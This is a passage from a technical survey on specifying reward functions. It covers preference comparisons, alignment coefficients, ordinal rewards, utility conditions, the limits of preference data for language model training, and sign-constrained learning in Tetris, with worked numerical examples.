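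*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) narrows the region with demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops as well as comparisons, converting each into half-spaces. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, because a good demonstration implies that many alternatives are worse, while a comparison covers only one pair. Comparisons left the smallest region when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback can leave several rewards possible if it comes from a single environment, because some trade-offs may never arise there, but using imaginary outcomes avoids this limit.

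### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Once a designer has chosen weights, it is useful to know how well they reproduce a person's comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues measure this with the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, a form of Kendall's rank correlation:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal. The person doesn't have to rank every pair, so it also works with partial preferences.

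For example, suppose a reward gives a successful drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. But the coefficient counts every pair equally, and the one disagreement here is about whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash.

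In the hungry-and-thirsty grid world, practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot. But the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the agents, the time spent without hunger, so the coefficient was a stronger hint than it would have been with a real expert's ranking.

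Tuning weights by hand is slow even with the coefficient. In the later spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload than those who didn't, but they adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, only slightly less often than the others.

The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter candidate rewards for a racing game. Using a set of 400 preferences, the researchers found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once there were enough preferences. Their main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably didn't help much.

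### Comparing imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which combines imaginary outcomes with language models. It is meant for tasks where collecting real trajectories is expensive or dangerous.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a small set of attributes and write code to measure them. They also guess the range of each attribute's total over a whole run. A program then generates imaginary trajectories, each a list of totals drawn at random from these ranges. One might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown. A person or a model compares pairs of these lists, and the program fits the weights to these comparisons. To keep the comparisons manageable, the two trajectories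 in a pair differ on at most two attributes.

If the answers contain no mistakes, EARS uses linear programs like those above to find the smallest and largest values of V(x) − V(y) in the region for each candidate pair. A pair is still open if one value is negative and the other positive, and EARS picks the open pair with the widest gap between them. This rule differs from halving the region. For the designer who has ranked the weights, V(D) − V(C) runs from −1 to 3, a gap of 4, and V(B) − V(C) runs from −1 to 2, a gap of 3. The rule selects D and C over B and C, although 89% of the weights already favour D over C. (EARS itself would skip both pairs, because each differs on three attributes.) EARS also lets every weight run from −1 to 1, so it has to learn the signs of the weights, which Shi and Knox's method is given at the start.

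Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling automated cars on a highway. Each task had two target rewards. In one test, a language model received a detailed description of the target, including its exchange rates, and either wrote a reward directly or answered EARS's questions. The table shows the average trajectory alignment coefficient with the target over three runs.

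| Target reward | Model writes the reward | Model answers EARS's questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
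| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did clearly better on the first and third targets. The other differences are small compared with the standard errors, which reach 0.20. Surprisingly, a model given the exchange rates in words could still write a reward that ranked trajectories so badly. With a vaguer description, like one a careful stakeholder might write, EARS raised the coefficient from 0.27 to 0.85 for health risk but lowered it from 0.27 to about zero on the harder traffic target.

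In another test, the answers came from the target reward, with random errors added. After 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin ones. These figures are probably too favourable. The target rewards are defined for real trajectories, so the researchers had to fit a substitute that could score imaginary ones, and they fitted it to the same trajectories they used for evaluation. The test with a language model's answers does not have this problem.

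None of these experiments tested EARS's questions on people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that people may find it hard to judge trajectories that could never happen. They also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, so it is unclear how much the better rankings would improve behaviour.

### When the answers or the model are wrong

Shi and Knox assume that the designer answers every comparison correctly. Their program presents only pairs whose order is not settled by earlier answers, so a new answer can't contradict the earlier ones. They count this as an advantage, but it also means that a wrong answer goes undetected and permanently rules out the true weights. They have not yet tested their method in experiments.

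Mistakes are likely, because a pair that splits the region evenly usually involves a difficult trade-off. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment, answers to the hardest phone-plan questions were inconsistent enough to imply that at least 11% were mistakes, if the mistakes were independent. At that rate, the chance of giving 25 correct answers in a row is about 5%. A mistake about two nearly equal trips does little harm, since weights just across the boundary are almost right, but a careless mistake on an early question can do much more harm.

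If the designer's statements conflict, Greco and colleagues use a program that finds the smallest set of statements to remove. Running it again can reveal alternative sets, and the designer chooses which statements to withdraw. The designer can also sort statements by confidence. The most certain ones give a short but reliable list of necessary preferences, and the less certain ones extend it.

Another solution is to make wrong answers unlikely instead of impossible. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which EARS uses for noisy answers, gives the probability that a person prefers x to y as

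1 / (1 + e^−(V(x) − V(y))).

An answer then makes the weights on the wrong side of the boundary less plausible, without ruling them out. However, the usual loss for fitting this model grows without limit as the reward disagrees more strongly with an answer, so a few wrong answers can have a large influence. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) propose a loss, based on a smooth version of the alignment coefficient, that caps the penalty for each answer. They prove that, as the smooth version approaches the exact one, random errors don't change which reward is best. The proof assumes that every answer is more likely right than wrong, and that some reward of the chosen form fits all the true preferences. In tests on the spacecraft and two simulated robots, the new loss did at least as well as the usual one.

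Sometimes the designer can't rank two trajectories. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call them incomparable and treat this answer as evidence that the objectives conflict. Their model learns a separate score for each objective instead of a single total. They prove that with more than one objective, no model that meets their requirements for incomparability can have a convex loss for every answer, so the fitting may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

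The reward may also not be a weighted sum of the attributes. Shi and Knox, like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, rely on the attributes to capture any nonlinearity, for instance by scoring blood sugar by its medical risk instead of its raw level. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the attributes that the models had designed with the simulator's raw measurements, the coefficient fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin target and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other.

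A designer can check both assumptions by answering a few questions whose answers the region already implies, such as by repeating an earlier trade-off between speed and cheapness at a different level of safety. If an answer contradicts the region and the designer stands by it after reconsidering, the weighted sum is probably wrong, and more comparisons won't help.

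## From ranking outcomes to ranking policies

A designer who has ranked every outcome correctly may still not know which policy is best. When chance affects what happens, a policy gives each of several trajectories some probability, so ranking policies means ranking gambles. The ranking of outcomes settles only some of those comparisons.

### Two rewards with the same order

In an example from Weng (2011), *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, an agent in state 1 chooses between two actions. Action a gives a small reward and keeps the agent in state 1. Action b gives a big reward but half the time moves the agent to state 2, where it earns nothing for one step and then returns to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

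Suppose the big reward is 2, the small one is 1 and nothing is 0. Always choosing a has a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. For always choosing b, let v₁ and v₂ be the expected returns from the two states. Then

v₁ = 2 + 0.5 × (0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂) and v₂ = 0 + 0.5v₁.

Substituting v₂ gives v₁ = 2 + 0.375v₁, so v₁ = 2/0.625 = 3.2, and b is better. Changing the rewards to 10, 9 and 0 keeps their order, but always choosing a now returns 9 × 2 = 18, while always choosing b returns 10/0.625 = 16, so a is better.

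With discounting, b collects an expected 1.6 big rewards and 0.4 zeros, while a collects 2 small rewards. Choosing b is therefore like giving up a sure small reward for an 80% chance of a big one, which is better only if the small reward is worth less than 80% of the big one. It is worth 50% in the first version and 90% in the second, so b is better in the first and a in the second. The order of the rewards alone allows any value between 0 and 100%.

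Even without chance, the order of rewards may not determine which policy is better. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, getting the largest reward and then nothing returns 2, while getting the middle reward twice returns 1.5. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the order is the same, but the returns are 10 and 13.5, so getting the middle reward twice is now better.

Weng proves that the order of the rewards is enough to determine the best policy if the reward takes only one value other than zero, as when the agent receives a reward only at a goal. Replacing that value with another of the same sign multiplies every return by the same positive number, so the best policy stays the same. With two different nonzero values, the designer has to get their ratio roughly right.

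### Values and utilities

Comparing whole trips instead of single rewards avoids the problem of adding rewards up, but a ranking of trips still doesn't settle which route is better when outcomes depend on chance. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the delivery vehicle's trips A, D, B and C have values of 49, 41, 37 and 36. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 rank the trips the same way, so they are an equally valid value function. If one route always produces trip D and another produces A or C with equal probability, the uncertain route has the higher average under the original values, 42.5 to 41, but the lower average under the second set, 2.5 to 3.

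Ranking gambles by their averages requires a utility function. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on when one exists. The ranking of gambles has to be complete and transitive, and it has to meet two more conditions:

- Gamble x is at least as good as y exactly when a mixture of x with some third gamble z is at least as good as the same mixture of y with z.
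- If y ranks between x and z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y.

The utility function is then unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. A designer can therefore set trip A's utility to 1 and trip C's to 0, and ask what chance of getting A, and otherwise C, would be exactly as good as getting D for certain. If the answer is 60%, D's utility is 0.6.

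### Independence for gambles

Preferential independence concerns only sure outcomes. An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if the ranking of gambles over it, with the others fixed, doesn't depend on the levels at which they are fixed. *Additive independence* is stronger still, requiring the ranking of gambles to depend only on each attribute's marginal probabilities, not on which levels occur together.

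Take two gambles over safety and speed, each with equal chances of two trips:

| Gamble | Average of safety × speed | Average of log safety + log speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 41 | 2.2 |
| (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 9 | 2.2 |

Both functions rank sure trips identically because one is the logarithm of the other. Under both, each attribute is also utility independent of the other. But both gambles give each attribute equal chances of being 9 or 1, so additive independence requires the gambles to have equal expected utility, which they have only under the sum.

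Mosler (1991), in *Multiattribute utility functions, partial information on coefficients, and efficient choice*, describes the forms that follow from these conditions. If each attribute is utility independent of the rest, utility is *multilinear*, which for two attributes means

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₁₂u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are utilities for the single attributes. With more attributes there are more products, but if every pair of attributes is also utility independent of the rest, one extra constant is enough to describe all the interactions. Under additive independence the products disappear.

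The comparisons in the previous section were all between sure outcomes. Such comparisons can identify the weights in V, but any increasing function of V fits the same answers and may rank gambles differently. If additive independence holds, utility is also a sum. Under the conditions of Debreu's theorem, two sums that give the same ranking differ only by a positive affine transformation, so V can serve as the utility function. A designer can test for additive independence with the two gambles in the table. A designer who would rather have one bad attribute for certain than risk two at once will prefer the second gamble. An agent that maximizes the average of V would then take risks that this designer would refuse.

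### What adding rewards over time assumes

A return also adds up rewards over time, which requires further assumptions. Weng describes a trajectory by how many times it earns each possible reward, with later rewards discounted if the designer wishes. This already assumes that timing matters only through the discount. Weng then proves that a sum of numerical rewards gives the ranking of these counts exactly when:

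- the ranking is complete and transitive;
- adding the same reward to two trajectories doesn't change which is better;
- any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any disadvantage.

The second condition fails for a designer who considers a vehicle's second collision worse than its first. Recording earlier collisions in the state can fix this, because the first and second collisions can then have different rewards. The third condition excludes absolute priorities. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) gives the example of a medical agent for which no number of cured patients should make up for one death.

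A goal that no reward function can express may still have a best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any point the agent could reach. A complete and transitive ranking of gambles doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their counterexample, the best plan at the start never takes a certain action, but taking it becomes better after one particular first observation, so no policy is best at both points.

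They prove that a weaker version of the mixing condition is enough to rule this out. If x is at least as good as y, mixing both with the same z must not reverse the ranking, though it may produce a tie. Two kinds of goal meet this condition but cannot be written as rewards. One ranks every policy with any chance of an unacceptable event below every policy with none. The other compares policies by the expected value of one quantity and uses a second only to break ties, much like the priority for obedience that Benavoli and colleagues recommend. Such priorities therefore don't prevent a best policy from existing, but an algorithm that maximizes a single expected return cannot represent them exactly.

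### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

How much can a designer change a reward without changing the ranking of policies? Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, answer this for language models. A model's policy gives each response y to each prompt x some probability, and its value is the sum of its expected rewards over all prompts. Two rewards r and r′ rank all policies alike exactly when

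r(x, y) = a × r′(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constant b(x) for each prompt. The constant can vary because every policy gives one response to each prompt and so collects the same b(x). The multiplier cannot vary. Doubling the rewards on medical prompts alone, for example, would make a medical error count for more compared with bad style elsewhere.

The proof uses mixtures of policies. If two rewards rank all policies alike, a policy's expected total under one must be an increasing function of its expected total under the other. Both totals change linearly as one policy is mixed into another, so the function's graph must be a straight line.

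For an agent that acts over many steps, adding the same constant to every return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward at each step can change it. In the grid example from the first section, the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal.

Most preference data for language models consists of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but if the fix is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, the first is far better. They prove that no algorithm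 that uses only such comparisons can always select the best available model. The problem arises because training can't produce every combination of responses. If a developer could choose the response to each prompt separately, rankings would be enough, because the best policy would be to choose the top response to each prompt.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study a model that can't tell some queries apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. A version of their example has three queries and three strategies:

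| Query | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Strategy 3 is not the best on any query, but it has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 and 1. If its three scores were 0.1 instead, every comparison would come out the same, but its total would be 0.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For some objective, the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They expect the problem to be worst for robust strategies such as checking and backtracking, which often lose to a cleaner answer but rarely fail badly.

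Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. Giving an amount took raters about 6% to 10% longer than making a plain comparison. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. However, the payments were hypothetical, and most real models differ on far more than three prompts.

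### When the order is enough

A ranking of responses is enough to determine what a model does if it always gives the highest-scoring one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out in *The Sign Estimator* that a ranking is not enough in ordinary fine-tuning, where a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The probability of each response is then proportional to its original probability times e^(u/γ), where u is its utility and γ is the strength of the penalty. If three responses start out equally likely and γ = 1, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 rank the responses the same way but give probabilities of 73%, 27% and almost zero.

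The order can also determine the differences if utility is known to be a weighted sum. Comparisons over a rich enough set of outcomes then fix the weights up to a common multiplier, which determines the ranking of all policies. Aouad and colleagues use this fact to learn the average utility of people with different tastes. Their method chooses the reward that predicts the most individual choices correctly, instead of fitting how often people choose each option. They prove that it recovers the order of average utilities if individual tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with 200 artificial personas, it reduced the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%.

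Symmetry is an important condition, because without it most answers can favour an option that is worse on average. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1, the rest value it at −10, and the alternative is worth 0. The option's average value is −2.3, but under the usual model of noisy choices about 51% of answers favour it, because people who care only slightly about it still choose it fairly often. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of example against the standard method, but their own method would also get this one wrong because it follows the majority.

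### What the signs still settle

If the return is a weighted sum of attribute totals, the expected return is the same weighted sum of expected totals:

expected return = w₁ × expected safety + w₂ × expected speed + w₃ × expected cheapness.

One policy is therefore at least as good as another under all nonnegative weights exactly when its expected total is at least as high on every directed attribute. Cumulative dominance and the linear programs for weight regions also apply to policies, with expected totals in place of scores.

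A known order of rewards can be handled in the same way. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, counts how often a policy earns each reward or a better one. In the two-state example, b earns an expected 1.6 big rewards, against none for a. Counting small and big rewards together, b earns 1.6 and a earns 2. The difference in expected return is

b − a = 1.6 × (big − small) − 0.4 × (small − nothing).

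Both gaps are positive, but b is higher on one count and lower on the other, so the reward order alone doesn't determine which policy is better. The difference is 1.2 with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and −2 with rewards of 10, 9 and 0.

Dominance in expected totals is no longer enough to rank two policies if the designer knows only that utility increases with each attribute. Suppose the vehicle can take a main road that always gives safety 6 and speed 6, or a shortcut that gives (6, 10) half the time and (5, 1) otherwise. The shortcut's expected scores are 5.5 and 5.5, so the main road is better under every weighted sum. But suppose the parcel is a medicine that must arrive quickly, and utility is safety + speed, plus 20 if speed is at least 8. This function increases with both attributes, yet it gives the main road 12 and the shortcut an average of (36 + 6)/2 = 21. As *Distributional Multi-Objective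 Decision Making* (2023) notes, a policy that is dominated in expected totals may still be best for some people.

The result also depends on whether we average before or after applying the utility function. If we average the shortcut's scores first, its utility is only 11 and the main road wins. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) distinguishes these two criteria and recommends averaging the utilities when a person's utility comes from a single run, as the patient's does. An operator who cares only about average performance over thousands of trips might prefer to average the scores first. The two criteria always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum.

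For single runs with an unknown utility function, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposes *first-order stochastic dominance*. With one attribute, this is the test applied to money lotteries in the second section. With several attributes, the test depends on what the designer assumes about utility. The two middle rows of the table follow from Mosler's results.

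| Utility function | Policy P is at least as good as Q if and only if |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | P's expected total is at least as high on every attribute |
| Sum of increasing curves | On each attribute, P is at least as likely to reach any given level |
| Sum of increasing curves and their products, with no negative coefficients | P is at least as likely to reach any given levels on any group of attributes at once |
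| Any increasing function | P is at least as likely to land in any set of outcomes that improvements cannot leave |

The outcomes with safety of at least 9 or speed of at least 9 form one such set, since improving an outcome in the set never takes it out. In the earlier table, the gamble between (9, 1) and (1, 9) always lands in this set, while the gamble between (9, 9) and (1, 1) does so half the time. But the second gamble is more likely to reach 9 on both attributes, so neither gamble is better under every increasing utility function, although they tie under every additive one.

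Mosler also covers designers who can rank the coefficients but don't know the shapes of the curves. The test then resembles cumulative dominance, with differences in the probability of reaching given levels in place of differences in scores. Ranking the coefficients often adds little. If two policies are equally likely to reach some level of safety, the safety curve might rise only at that level, in which case a lead at other levels can't make up for a deficit on speed. With yes-or-no attributes, the shapes of the curves aren't uncertain, so the ranking is as useful as it was for sure outcomes.

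### Rules that use only the order

A designer can also replace the expected return with a rule that doesn't use differences between rewards. Weng (2011) proposed comparing policies with a *reference point*, such as an acceptable path for a robot crossing dangerous ground, or the past games of a good human player. If no reward is worse than zero, each reward is assigned a value equal to the number of nonzero rewards in the reference that it is at least as good as. These values form an ordinary reward function, so standard algorithms can maximize it.

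However, the choice of reference also determines how much rewards are worth relative to each other. In the two-state example, always choosing a collects two small rewards. If that policy is the reference, big and small rewards are both worth 2, and a wins by 4 to 3.2. If the reference is always choosing b, a big reward is worth 1.6 and a small one is worth 0, and b wins by 2.56 to 0, so each policy wins when it is the reference. The result also depends on how ties are counted. If a tie with the reference counted as half a win, b would beat a by 3.2 to 2 even with a as the reference.

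Another option is to compare *quantiles*, as Gilbert and Weng proposed in 2016. The median rule, for example, sorts each policy's results from worst to best and ranks policies by the trajectory in the middle. It needs only an order of trajectories and can't produce cycles, because it represents each policy by a single position in that order. But it ignores how bad the results below the median are. A policy that crashes on 49% of trips and drives perfectly on the rest would beat one that always drives well but not quite perfectly.

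The third common rule ranks one policy above another if it is more likely to do better when each runs once. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows that this rule can favour a policy that risks a rare disaster. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 with probability 90% and −20 otherwise. The rule ranks the risky action higher because it does better nine times out of ten, although its average reward is −1.1. Numerical rewards don't always prevent this mistake. In Yu's tests, GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, also chose the risky action in all 20 runs, because it rescales rewards by their spread within each group of samples.

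The same rule can produce cycles. Weng gives an example with five rewards, which can be restated as three policies:

| Policy | Possible results |
| --- | --- |
| P | Second-best 51% of the time, worst 49% |
| Q | Always the middle result |
| R | Best 49% of the time, second-worst 51% |

P beats Q 51% of the time, and Q beats R 51% of the time. But R beats P 74% of the time, so the three policies form a cycle in which each loses to another more often than it wins. Weng's 2017 paper lists three responses: assume that cycles don't occur, use a stronger voting rule, or choose a policy at random, with probabilities set so that no single policy beats the random choice on average.

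The last two responses can recommend different policies. The Borda count, a voting rule, scores each policy by its average chance of beating the others. R wins with 61%, ahead of Q with 50% and P with 39%. The best random choice instead selects Q about 92% of the time and each of the others about 4%. The Borda winner also depends on whether P is available, even though P comes last, because Q beats R when P is removed.

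Zap and colleagues built learning agents that use a similar score, the average chance that an action earns a better reward than the other available actions. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part arm, these agents eventually did about as well as ordinary ones but usually needed more computing time, up to about twice as much. The arm task is an easy test of ordinal rewards because its standard version gives −1 per step and 0 at the goal, and with only one nonzero value, the order of the rewards determines the best policy.

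Yu's agents learn from comparisons of what happens in the rest of each trajectory rather than of single rewards, so the comparisons already account for how rewards add up. Yu proves that in an environment without randomness, the best policy is stable under this training and any policy that could be improved is unstable. In a random environment, training favours actions that win comparisons more often over actions with higher average returns. Across six simulated environments, agents did not perform detectably worse with comparisons than with numerical returns at the same points in time. However, on a simulated running robot, the agents trained on comparisons did worse than PPO, a standard algorithm, with numerical rewards.

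## Training agents and language models on signed attributes

A designer can also keep numerical rewards and use the known directions to help an agent learn. Options include removing dominated actions before the agent chooses, forbidding negative weights, penalizing differences between weights, and building a network whose output cannot fall when an input rises. Much of the early evidence comes from the video game Tetris. Language model developers now use signed attributes more directly, as lists of criteria that add or subtract points.

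### Directions in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces of different shapes fall one at a time onto a grid. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Researchers usually give a reward of 1 for each cleared row. As Algorta and Şimşek (2019) describe in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, most programs choose where to put a piece by computing a weighted sum of features for each possible placement. The best program until 2008 used a formula that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average player, had tuned by hand:

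score = eroded cells − landing height − row transitions − column transitions − wells − 4 × holes.

Eroded cells measure how much the piece helps clear rows, transitions count the changes between full and empty cells, and wells are gaps with full cells on both sides. The program cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game, although five of its six weights have the same size.

A hole does not itself reduce the reward, which counts only cleared rows. The minus sign on holes is a prediction that they will make rows harder to clear later, so it belongs in the score the program uses to choose actions, not in the reward. If a sign in the score is wrong, the program clears fewer rows, and a learning algorithm can use that evidence to correct it. But if a sign in the reward is wrong, the agent gets more reward for doing the wrong thing, and nothing in its training reveals the mistake.

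### Discarding dominated placements

Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016) found in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* that a program can often choose well without knowing the exact weights. The median number of possible placements for a piece is 17. Discarding dominated placements, which requires only the signs of the weights, reduced the median to 3. Discarding cumulatively dominated placements, which also requires the order of the weights, reduced it to 1. The signs and order of the weights therefore leave a single placement in at least half of all decisions.

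This is far better than the random model in the second section predicts. The later Tetris studies use eight features, and if 17 placements varied independently on that many features, about 16 would remain undominated. In Tetris, a poor placement tends to be bad in several ways at once, and many features take only a few values, so ties are common. The choices also still include the bad options, which engineers have usually removed before they compare designs. Algorta and Şimşek report that simple dominance also occurs in backgammon.

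### Pulling weights towards each other

When dominance leaves several candidates, the program needs weights. With little data, ordinary regression gives unstable ones, so statisticians add a penalty that favours simple solutions. *Ridge regression* and the *lasso*, two common methods, pull every weight towards zero. Lichtenberg and Şimşek proposed pulling the weights towards each other instead. Their method, STEW (Shrinkage Toward Equal Weights), minimizes

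sum of squared errors + λ × sum over all pairs of (wᵢ − wⱼ)².

With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the solution approaches equal weights. The designer has to direct the attributes first, or the penalty would pull the weights of good and bad attributes towards the same sign.

Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated and ordinary regression gives weights of 3, 2 and 1. A STEW penalty strong enough to halve the differences between the weights changes them to 2.5, 2 and 1.5. This changes the exchange rates between attributes, so it can change how outcomes rank. A ridge penalty that halves the weights gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which leaves the exchange rates and the ranking unchanged.

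Lichtenberg and Şimşek's theorem explains why equal weights are a good starting point. It compares two extreme models, one with every weight at zero and one with a single fitted value for all weights. Suppose there are p attributes, uncorrelated and suitably scaled, with true weights that average w̄, and the noise in the outcome has variance σ². The equal-weights model then has

- a squared bias that is lower by p × w̄²;
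- a total expected squared error that is lower by p × w̄² − σ², because estimating the common value adds some variance.

With true weights of 3, 2 and 1, setting all weights to zero gives a squared bias of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Setting them all to their average, 2, gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a reduction of 12, or 3 × 2². If the designer forgets to recode the second attribute, its true weight becomes −2 and the average falls to ⅔. The squared bias of equal weights is then 12.7, almost as bad as using no attributes. Most of the benefit of equal weights therefore comes from getting the signs right.

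The Tetris experiment used a 10 × 10 board and eight features, whose signs came from a program that already played well. Before each move, the learner simulated seven ten-move continuations from every possible placement, then chose the placement that cleared the most rows on average. Each choice became one training example. The learner then looked for weights that maximized the likelihood of its past choices minus the STEW penalty.

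With STEW, the learner averaged more than 1,000 rows per game after three training examples. It needed considerably more examples to play as well with ridge regression, a ban on negative weights, or no penalty. All the versions also used the signs to discard dominated placements, so STEW's advantage was in addition to any gain from doing that. Each example could take up to 2,380 simulated moves. After 100 examples, and at most 238,000 simulated moves, the average reached 4,800 rows. The algorithm with the best published Tetris results had used 8 million simulated moves in every round of training.

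### When the directions are unreliable

If an attribute is assumed to have a positive weight but its true weight is negative, a ban on negative weights typically holds the estimate at zero however much data arrives. A STEW penalty discourages negative weights without ruling them out, so enough data can overcome it.

Lichtenberg and Şimşek tested this in simulations with 20 attributes and 400 data sets per setting. When all the true weights were positive, STEW predicted best overall, usually followed by the sign-constrained lasso, which bans negative weights. They then drew the true weights from −0.5 to 1.5, making a quarter of the assumed signs wrong, and from −1 to 1, making half wrong. STEW's lead shrank but did not disappear. With half the signs wrong, the sign-constrained lasso did considerably worse than the ordinary lasso and ridge regression.

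STEW's remaining lead over ridge regression in the last setting is weak evidence for STEW, because it probably reflects how the software chose the penalty strengths. When true weights are spread evenly around zero, ridge regression with the best strength has a lower expected error than STEW at any strength. The damage from the sign constraint is easier to explain and matters more to a designer who is unsure of some attribute directions.

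STEW beat both a sign-constrained lasso and a method without directions on five of 13 real data sets and roughly matched them on the other eight. However, the signs in most of these tests came from a model fitted to the whole data set, including the cases held back for testing. When the researchers estimated the signs from the training cases alone, STEW did about as well on average as the method without directions. STEW also assumes that most attributes matter. In simulations where 90% of the 200 attributes were irrelevant, the lasso did better because it can set weights to exactly zero.

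### Learning the signs first

If the designer doesn't know the signs, an agent can learn them before it learns the weights. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the reasons for and against a decision before weighing them.

Their Tetris program starts with no signs. After each move, it checks whether the chosen placement was higher or lower on each feature than most of the alternatives. It gives a feature a sign once a binomial test on the running count rejects an even split. At a 5% threshold, for example, six choices in a row in the same direction would be enough, because a fair coin gives six identical results only 3% of the time. The program ignores features that have no sign yet and gives equal weight to the rest.

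Eight features allow only 2⁸ = 256 sets of signs. In one plotted run, the program had settled all eight signs after about 35 moves. It then switched to STEW, with a penalty that weakened as examples accumulated, so the weights could gradually become unequal.

Across 100 runs, this program learned faster than every alternative that started without signs, and it soon performed almost as well as a version that was given them at the start. Programs that estimated the signs and sizes of the weights together were still far behind after 400 moves. Having to work out the signs at the same time, rather than estimating the sizes, apparently slowed learning.

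The binomial test checks each feature without holding the others fixed, though, so it can give a wrong sign when features are correlated. If the fast trips in a sample are also the dangerous ones, good choices may tend to be slow, and the test could give speed a negative sign even though speed is good at any given level of safety. The second stage can correct this mistake because STEW allows weights to change sign.

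### Networks that can only increase

A designer who doubts that value is a weighted sum can use a neural network and still enforce the signs. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through simple functions. If no weight is negative and every function is increasing, raising one attribute can't lower any later value in the network, including the output.

The choice of curves matters. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Combined with nonnegative weights, ReLU can produce only functions whose slopes stay the same or get steeper. It can't express diminishing returns, or the preferences of the balanced designer from an earlier section, for whom V = speed + cheapness + the lower of the two. Letting the network also take minimums solves this, since

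V = the lower of (2 × speed + cheapness) and (speed + 2 × cheapness).

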